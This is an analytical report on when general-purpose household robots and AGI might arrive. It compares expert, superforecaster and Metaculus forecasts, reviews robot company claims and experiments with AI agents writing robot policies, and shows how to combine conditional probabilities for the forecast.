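Generality does matter indirectly, because a home robot can only be autonomous if it can handle whatever comes up. Suppose a narrow robot does 80% of the tidying and leaves the rest to its owner. The owner saves less than 80% of the time, because they have to be there to help when the robot stops in front of a chair. A slow robot that keeps needing help also can't be left to work while its owner is out. This problem is minor in a warehouse, where one employee can look after many robots and fewer unexpected things happen.

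### A general model that directs narrow skills

Manufacturers could combine general and narrow AI by having a general model interpret requests and choose from a set of separately trained skills, much as SayCan did in 2022. This design is close to what Drexler describes, and it lets the manufacturer test and improve each skill individually.

In Anthropic's tests, a learned policy did worse on familiar tasks when a general model supervised it than when it ran alone, though the strongest models helped on tasks the policy couldn't do by itself. The Galbot Team's results for hybrid control were more favourable. A sensible manufacturer might let the narrow skills run unsupervised on routine chores and use the general model for the rest.

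Whether this produces a general robot depends on how it acquires new skills. If an engineer has to record hundreds of demonstrations for each skill, the robot will have a long list of narrow abilities, and its general model will be little help with other tasks. If the owner can teach a skill by talking the robot through a job, as people did with π0.7 and the air fryer, the owner can keep adding skills at home. Only the second kind of robot could eventually satisfy the strong reading.

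### Is a restricted general model narrow?

A manufacturer could also install a general model and restrict it to certain tasks. In an early example, 1X initially blocked its robot from cooking. A company might well prefer this to building separate narrow systems, since it can maintain one model and give each product or customer different permissions. It could unblock chores as the robot became reliable at them, or charge extra for them.

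Permissions are harder to enforce than they sound. A robot that may tidy a kitchen but not cook has to recognise when tidying becomes cooking, for instance when putting a pan away means setting it on a hot hob. A list of forbidden words wouldn't catch this, so the restriction depends on the AI's own understanding of the scene, as in Pappas's example of pouring hot water.

A restricted general robot and a narrow one may look identical to a buyer. A reasonable test is what it would take to add another task. If the manufacturer only has to change a setting, the AI is general and only the product is narrow, whereas an AI that needs fresh training data or has to be replaced with a different model is narrow. A model that engineers have distilled to do one job would usually count as narrow, even though it came from a general model.

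On this test, a restricted general model satisfies the connected or the on-board reading, depending on where it runs. It doesn't satisfy the strong reading while most chores stay blocked, because that reading concerns what the robot does. The distinction between restricted general robots and narrow ones matters for forecasting because a policy change can lift the restrictions overnight on general robots already in homes, but it can't make a narrow robot general.

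### General models in homes, narrow ones in factories

The market may split between specialised machines and general-purpose robots. Rivière and Denain describe one view that companies have already divided manufacturing work between specialised machines and people who do the thinking, so few jobs remain where dexterity alone is the obstacle. On this view, more versatile robots would be useful but not transformative. They also point out that a robot that is trained on one task and can't transfer what it learned to others will lose to purpose-built automation. For example, a carmaker that welds the same joint all year has no reason to replace its welding arm.

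A small workshop that makes 50 units of one product and then switches to another can't justify a custom assembly line, but it might buy a robot that learns each new job in an afternoon. General robots could therefore spread among companies that currently have little automation, while the largest factories keep their narrow machines. BMW plans to have Figure 03 sort jumbled parts, which suggests that even large manufacturers have some work that fixed machines don't suit.

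Homes vary more than either, which favours general models, but household buyers are also the least willing to accept expensive hardware. It seems most likely that narrow machines will remain common for floors, lawns and other enclosed jobs, and that robots with arms and a long list of chores will use a general model, at first with many restrictions. The manufacturer's preference would then delay the strong reading from coming true in homes, but not prevent it. Reliability and safety look like more serious obstacles, because a company that had solved those problems would have little reason to keep the restrictions.

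### Evidence that would separate the two views

The observations in the table would be better evidence of whether manufacturers would use narrow AI than robot vacuum sales or advertisements that mention a "foundation model." Both sides expect robot vacuums to keep selling, and even DYNA's napkin folder has a foundation model.

| What to watch | Result that favours narrow AI | Result that favours general AI |
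|---|---|---|
| Blind tests without fine-tuning | Single-task policies stay level or ahead | A general policy beats them on most tasks |
| New chores for robots already sold | Each needs its own recordings or model | Owners can add them by explanation or a single demonstration |
| Requests from owners after a year | A few chores make up nearly all use | Owners keep asking for jobs that nobody advertised |
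| Blocked tasks | Manufacturers keep the blocks even as reliability improves | Manufacturers lift them |
| New homes and appliances | Builders redesign them around simple machines | They change little, and robots adapt |

Toyota's result for the policy without fine-tuning counts as evidence for narrow AI, but it dates from July 2025 and involved a model with a small language component. Repeating the test with a large VLA from 2026 would be the quickest of these tests to run. The owners' requests may be the most revealing, because they would show whether people value generality enough to use it. But they won't be available until a robot with many skills has spent a year in ordinary homes and its manufacturer publishes what people asked for.

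## When do forecasters expect artificial general intelligence?

Forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) anywhere from the next few years to the end of the century. Much of this range comes from differences in how surveys define AGI. Some definitions cover only desk work, others cover every job that people do, and one includes building a scale model of a racing car.

### Forecasts that leave out physical work

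The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in a given year, or by forecasting very accurately on a public platform.

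The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system could therefore qualify without being able to do any physical work.

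The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the institute took the median of each answer separately. The experts were estimating when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system appears.

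A smaller poll from October 2026 produced much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, meaning a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it by 2031.

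Both surveys leave out physical work, yet their medians are about two decades apart. Their different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because a model can be good at a wide range of tasks long before it beats nine in ten professionals at nearly everything they do. The respondents also differ, and 103 people is a small sample.

### Every task and every occupation

In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, presents the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Read strictly, this definition includes physical work such as housework.

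Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a survey in which researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2042, but gave even odds of automating every occupation only by 2098. This is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first.

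*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as ability, but the survey's wording was meant to exclude deployment. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* quotes the survey's instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and says that the survey randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions. Differences between the two groups are therefore unlikely to explain the 56-year gap. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of plumbers and nurses, while "every task" makes them think of exams and computer work. If so, some of the gap may reflect doubts about robots, but the survey didn't measure how much.

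The survey has other weaknesses. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, so the 2042 date doesn't reflect GPT-6 Astra or anything else from the 21 months in between.

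### Metaculus and the model Ferrari

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. As of 26 October 2026, its median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second.

The weakly general system does not need a body. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists its four tests: passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person; scoring at least 90% on sentences that require knowledge of the world; reaching the 75th percentile on a school mathematics exam; and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that such a system would arrive before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of them evidently think a system may already qualify without anyone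 having shown it.

The other question does include a robot. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduce its criteria. A single system has to:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to expose it;
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
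3. average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields;
4. solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system also has to be integrated enough to describe its progress while it builds the car, so separate programs for each test would not count.

The builders may choose any robot body that suits the job, and one success is enough. Suppose assembling the car takes 300 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, independently. It would finish only about one car in 20, but in 20 attempts it would have a 63% chance of finishing at least one. That could meet Metaculus's criteria, but a household robot with the same success rate at each step would fail to finish most long chores. The forecast date for the first general AI system therefore fits the connected reading of the question better than the strong one.

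### How much of the gap is due to robotics

The two Metaculus dates are about three years and two months apart. The gap was just over four years in July 2026, when the dates were August 2028 and October 2032. In October 2025, it was five years and eight months, according to the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

Car assembly is the only criterion that needs an entirely new kind of ability. The knowledge and programming tests look easy for a 2026 frontier model, but general models have done badly at precise assembly. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, also notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that robotics is lagging and could make this definition harder to meet than one based on remote work.

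But the two-hour Turing test could account for some of the gap. It is much harder than a short conversation, and companies have little reason to build a model that hides being an AI. The first general system also has to meet all its criteria, so its date depends on whichever takes longest. Suppose only the Turing test and the car are in doubt, and they are independent. Forecasters give an even chance that both will be done by November 2030. If the Turing test alone had a 70% chance by then, the car would need a chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 71%, so the car alone would reach even odds before November 2030.

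Robotics probably accounts for more than half of the gap, or about one and a half to three years. This is a judgement, because the published dates don't separate the effect of each criterion. Forecasts for a version of the question without the car would show how much of the gap is due to robotics.

The table sets the forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | Does it require physical ability? | Date of even odds |
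|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | September 2027 |
| Cybernews poll | No | 2031 at the latest (median respondent) |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Yes, one assembly job | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | No | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | 2098 |

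Forecasts that include physical tasks aren't always later than those that don't. AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for when AI could do every task, including physical ones, than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for office work alone. The dates depend at least as much on how good the AI has to be, who answers and how the question is worded as on whether physical tasks are included.

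### Why some forecasters expect AGI soon

Much of the case for early dates rests on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 80% of the time.

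When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon of any AI model was 1.5 hours, meaning the model could complete tasks that take human experts that long about 80% of the time. The median expert expected the longest horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and gave even odds of it reaching eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

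The experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight hours by 2030 means doubling only about once every three years. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 5.75 doublings from Mythos's horizon. AI would reach month-long tasks in autumn 2029 if the horizon doubled every seven months, but not until about 2043 if it doubled every three years.

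Even the faster rate might not lead to AGI, because METR's tasks are easier to score than most jobs and involve no physical work. A model can also become skilled with software without becoming skilled at movement, as GPT-5.5 did.

Forecasters who give early dates also expect AI to speed up its own development. Better models would do more of the research that produces the next models, so each generation would take less time to develop than the last. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers said AI could already improve itself this way with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected it to do so within two years.

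But research also requires experiments, which take time on scarce computers, so Amdahl's law limits the gain. If experiments took up half the time between an idea and a result, even infinitely fast AI researchers could cut a 14-year wait only to seven years. That would still be important, but it wouldn't bring AGI within months.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, is among the best-known groups forecasting early dates for AGI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that three of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Everyone else in the comparison who changed their forecast between January and April also moved it earlier. They were all reacting to the same new models, so their agreement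 is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

### Why others expect it much later

One reason to expect later dates is reliability. An AI that succeeds four times out of five still needs somebody to find and fix its failures, and the last few may be the hardest to eliminate. But as models' horizons lengthen, they usually become more reliable on shorter tasks. If a model's 80% horizon rises from 90 minutes to three hours, it will usually complete 90-minute tasks more than 80% of the time. Whether reliability will keep improving until it matches that of a good professional is much less certain.

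Forecasts also depend on the supply of computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that forecasts based on trends in processors, investment and training put AGI in the 2030s. Those trends require companies to spend far more on each generation of models, which they can't do forever. If spending levels off, the forecast dates should move later. However, training is becoming more efficient, which would allow a lot of progress even on a fixed budget. Further efficiency gains may be hard to find without ever larger experiments.

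Some researchers doubt that language models can lead to AGI. These models learn from far more examples than a person does, and they may do well on a test because the test resembles their training data. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

AGI could need a breakthrough and still arrive soon. About 68 of the 103 respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and about 54 said it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. The timing of a breakthrough is hard to predict, so needing one is a better reason to forecast a wide range of dates than a late date.

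### How past forecasts have fared

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that academics grew wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when earlier promises about AI had failed. It adds that researchers now find it very hard to name a concrete task that AI surely won't be able to do soon.

The main forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet because their dates haven't arrived. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts gave even odds of AGI by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, gave a later date, 2061, and its next three rounds gave 2059, 2047 and 2042. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years, so respondents in the first round seem to have been too pessimistic by the standards of those in the last. The pool of respondents also changed, growing from 352 in 2016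 to 2,778 in 2023.

Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This miss suggests treating the superforecasters' late dates for AGI from that time with caution, though one miss doesn't discredit a method. Also in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, a group of 33 superforecasters gave only a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by 2048. Metaculus users now give a 75% chance by October 2036.

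80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, so their forecasts may err in the other direction. The date in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has also been unstable, moving from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025, then back to November 2030 a year later. Some of this movement could come from new forecasters, as the total number rose from about 1,500 to 1,900.

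Predictions that AI will take over jobs have often been too early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years, yet hospitals still employ them in large numbers. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a system can do well on a set of images without being ready to take over the job. A household robot also has to do the whole job, so it may arrive later than the date forecast for AI to pass a test, even if that forecast is accurate.

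## When do forecasters expect general-purpose robots, and how do the conditions combine?

Forecasts for general-purpose robots run from 2027 to some time after 2036. As with forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the dates often refer to different achievements, such as a good demonstration, a factory job or a machine that can work alone in a kitchen. Many of the forecasters also have a financial interest in robots.

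### Forecasts from robot companies

According to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in March 2025 that the problem was a few years away, not five. If "a few" means three, his forecast was for March 2028. Nvidia sells computers and software to robot makers, so it profits from their optimism even if their robots disappoint.

Gao Yang, co-founder and chief scientist of the Chinese company Spirit AI, gives a more specific forecast in BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). He expects robots to reach a "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027, meaning that a robot given a spoken instruction will take a series of reasonable actions to attempt the task. This is a modest standard, since the robot need not succeed. GPT-3 appeared about two and a half years before ChatGPT brought language models to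 a mass audience, and a similar delay would put a popular robot at the end of 2029.

Gao expects the first industrial uses within one to two years and simple commercial services after that. He says homes are far harder and gives no date for them. His company, Spirit AI, has raised more than $670 million since 2024, which gives him a reason to sound confident, so his caution about homes is more persuasive.

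OpenAI is also developing a humanoid. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that he expected an impressive demonstration in 2027, but that humanoids wouldn't be common on the streets for several more years.

The boldest forecast comes from the head of a humanoid company, who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, according to Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). That would take about 13 million robots. Companies sold roughly 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025, so sales would have to more than quadruple every year through 2030, even if every robot went to an American home. SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year over eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology.

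### Forecasts that have come due

The bet that Hanson declined in 1991 had a deadline of 1 January 2010, and no robot could clean an ordinary house by then. He blames his misjudgement partly on inexperience, since he had worked in AI for only seven years and hadn't asked older researchers, who tended to remember slow progress. He later guessed that widespread robot cleaning was at least two decades away, which means 2030 at the earliest, and that seems right so far.

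A more recent forecast by the AI critic Gary Marcus has also held up. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that domestic humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" that year. Tesla's Optimus didn't go on sale in 2026, and Tau's supervised robots had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November.

Brooks has the longest record. He published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he declared two of his robot forecasts settled early because he saw no chance of success before 2028.

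| Robot | Brooks's 2018 forecast | His assessment in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a parcel from a van to just inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Settled: no plausible demonstration yet |
| Helps older people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Settled: no repeatable demonstration of even one task |
| Gets around almost any American home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No lab demonstration, so the product dates may be too early |
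| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | No earlier than 2030, but by 2040 | Open |
| Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

This record is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is also right if it never happens. In the table, only the forecast about hands has a latest date, and that date is 14 years away. Brooks was right that these robots would take a long time, but his record gives little indication of how long. He also judges his own forecasts. His company Robust AI sells mobile robots for warehouses and factories, so he has a commercial interest in a different kind of machine.

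Some of Brooks's criticisms of humanoids also look outdated. In January 2026, he listed 12 problems with the promises that humanoid companies make, including that batteries last minutes rather than hours, that the robots can't recharge themselves and that they do no practical work. But NEO runs for about four hours, Scientific American had already described a UBTech humanoid that swaps its own battery, and Figure's robot had spent ten months at BMW. His criticism about remote operators holds up better, because 1X and Tau still depend on them.

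Brooks is the best-known sceptic, but his longer-term forecasts leave room for a general household robot within the next few decades. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, but in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* he also expects plenty of humanoid robots within 15 years. He thinks they will look neither like today's models nor like people. In the January scorecard, he describes robots with wheels, one to three arms and often simple grippers. Such a robot could satisfy the strong reading of the question by the 2050s if it could do most of the chores.

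### Would AGI bring capable robots quickly?

AGI forecasts matter here because a system that could do engineers' work might speed up robotics. It could design better hands and motors, write and debug control software, and produce training data by building simulations or directing robots as they practise. A company could also run thousands of copies at once.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, production of 7,000 humanoids a year would reach a million in a little over seven years. But this assumes full automation, which requires robots that can already do the physical work in factories. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how fast capable robots could spread than of how soon AGI would make them capable. Moorhouse interviewed Binder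 in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

A more capable AI might also be able to use a less capable body. It could plan around a weak arm, or notice that an object was slipping and change its grip. But remotely operated robots are rare, even though many people would presumably operate one for low pay. This suggests that today's bodies are too slow, fragile or expensive for most manual jobs, even when a person controls them. An AI built into the robot would at least not have to work through an awkward headset, as a human operator does.

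According to *The industrial explosion*, robotics is also improving more slowly than AI. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to do so. At these rates, robots would take three to 13 years to improve tenfold, while chips and algorithms together could do so in a little over two. AGI might raise all of these rates, but building a robot that helps build other robots would still take longer than copying software.

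### Experiments with AI agents as robot engineers

In 2026, several teams tested a small part of this idea by having AI agents write or improve robot policies. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, did it on real two-armed robots, in four steps:

1. With feedback from people, an agent sets limits on the robot's movements and writes programs that detect success and put the objects back afterwards.
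2. The agent then works alone. It reads earlier research, chooses a training method and edits the code.
3. The robot tries the new policy, and the program from the first step scores each attempt.
4. The agent studies the recordings, changes the code and repeats the process.

The agents' policies reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, but each attempt allowed eight retries. A policy that succeeded on only 44% of independent tries would reach 99% within eight tries. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is itself useful. That is true for a pin, but recovery is less useful when a mistake could break the object, as with a wine glass. The reset programs also often returned the robot to the start of the hardest part of the task, so these figures don't measure success on a whole chore.

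Working with real robots was much harder for the agents than working in simulation. All three agents solved the block-sliding task Push-T in simulation, but only one solved it with real robots. Friction and the block's movement varied between attempts, which made it harder to tell whether a change to the code had helped.

More robots sped up the work, but not in proportion. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two. If part of that time is fixed and the rest shrinks in proportion to the number of robots, about an hour and a half would remain however many robots were added. The agents spent much of their time reading each other's results while the robots stood idle. A faster AI would shorten the reading, but not the time it takes to push the block.

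*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models in simulation. Each model wrote a program for five tasks, such as hanging up a tool and plugging in a USB-C connector, then revised it twice after seeing how it performed. The table gives success rates on new arrangements of the same tasks. A human-written policy succeeded 82% of the time.

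| Model | First version | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | 41% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |

The best agent almost matched the human policy. GPT-6 Astra, which did well at controlling robot arms directly, barely improved its program, so finding out why a robot failed is evidently a separate skill from controlling it directly. Small differences in the table may be noise, since Opus 5 did worse (74%) when it had more time to think.

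Chen and colleagues think the agents mostly had enough information but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. One agent, told only whether each attempt to hang a wrench had succeeded, kept rewriting the final reach, although the mistake came earlier, when its program misjudged the position of the wrench's ring. Its success rate was 7%, compared with 90% for an agent that received a report on each stage. An AGI would presumably be better at this kind of diagnosis, so the result supports the case for acceleration.

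The agents also started with a lot of human help, including expert code for the specific tasks. *CaP-X* (2026) reports that success rates across 12 models fell as researchers removed such human-made building blocks, although extra computation and feedback made up for some of the loss. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Hang Yu, 2026) describes a system that can run rounds of training and testing unattended. In the paper's only comparison, which was entirely in simulation, this system and other methods that picked versions by their test results did 5.6 to 10 percentage points worse than taking the last version.

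AI agents can therefore already do some of a robot engineer's work, provided that somebody has defined the task and a program can score it. Housework is harder to score than putting a pin in a hole, which a camera can check, because people differ on what counts as a tidy living room.

### Factories and buyers

Even perfect designs would have to be tested and produced. Engineers can test reliability faster by running many robots at once, but wear is harder to test quickly. If a hand has to last five years, they can shorten the test by running the hand day and night, though they might miss damage from age, dirt or children.

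Adoption has usually taken longer still. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs another 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware needs longer. In 1987, he first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway. In 2026, the market leader, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small share of the city's cars.

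When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten these periods to about ten years, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". His historical examples support him, but none involved a technology that could do engineering work itself. His 20-year figure is also for wide adoption, and a product can be on sale long before most people own one. If robots could do most chores in a laboratory by 2035, the first good household models might reach shops in the early 2040s and still be rare in 2055.

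### Multiplying the steps

One way to combine these requirements is to estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a demanding outcome, in which AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and companies use it on a large scale. Each probability in their table is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and the last column gives the running product.

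| Step, by 2043 | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
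| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

For the robot step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow $10 an hour for the body, of a $25 hourly total. If a robot lasts 20,000 hours, it can cost $10 × 20,000 = $200,000. They also suppose that AI does a tenth of the world's work and needs robots for most of it, which comes to 800 billion robot hours a year. At 20,000 hours per robot, that would require 40 million new robots a year.

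The price part of this step already looks easy. Figure 03 and NEO both cost less than $200,000, although neither can do the work yet. The assumed lifetime is also plausible for simpler machines, but a walking robot has more parts that can fail. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, an upper-body robot from his former company, had run for 35,236 hours when its factory shut it down.

Scale is the main difficulty. Annual humanoid sales would have to grow by about 62% every year for 18 years to go from 7,000 in 2025 to 40 million in 2043. At 38%, a rate Brooks calls "very high", they would reach 40 million around 2052. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also count wheeled robots, which would make 40 million easier to reach.

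The strong reading of the question about household robots requires much less than this. A robot can be on ordinary sale even if there aren't tens of millions of others and robots don't do a tenth of the world's work. The deadline is also about a decade later. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate for household robots, although the method could still apply to them.

### When the conditions depend on one another

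Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. The arithmetic is nevertheless correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For four conditions A, B, C and D, the rule is:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) × P(D if A, B and C)

The conditions are related, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to judge each separately and multiply the probabilities as if they were independent. The example below uses four of the conditions for the strong reading: a general model can control a body well enough (A), the body is adequate (B), somebody can sell the result (C), and manufacturers prefer generality (D). The model also needs somewhere to run, but the example treats this as certain because it can run in a data centre or on the robot. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

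| | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conditions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 31% |
| Success in A helps the rest | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 62% |

The second row is higher because a model that can do most chores would make the other conditions more likely. It could make up for some of the body's weaknesses, and investors would pay for better hands once the software could use them. A robot that broke fewer glasses would be easier to sell. Manufacturers would also have less reason to build separate narrow systems.

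Both rows can describe the same beliefs about each condition taken alone. In the second row, the body could still have an 80% chance of being adequate overall, if that chance is 95% when A succeeds and 20% when A fails. Separate probabilities of 80%, 80%, 70% and 70% are compatible with any combined probability from 0% to 70%. Someone who gives only those four numbers has therefore said little about the combined probability, which also depends on how the conditions are linked.

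Success in one step can also make success in a later one less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI would raise the risk of war and strict regulation, so they lower their probabilities of avoiding them. Similarly, regulators may accept a robot that only folds towels but refuse one that can attempt any task. If this cut C in the second row from 0.9 to 0.6, the combined probability would fall from 62% to 41%.

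Alternative routes can be just as important. If legged robots had a 50% chance of being adequate and wheeled ones had an independent 60% chance, the chance that at least one type was adequate would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. A forecaster who considered only legged robots would put condition B at 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this error by defining their steps broadly. Their robot step does allow for different kinds of body, but their 40% for fast learning is harder to defend. They assume that AI must learn skills faster than people do, whereas a household robot could learn a skill slowly once and pass it to every other robot of its kind.
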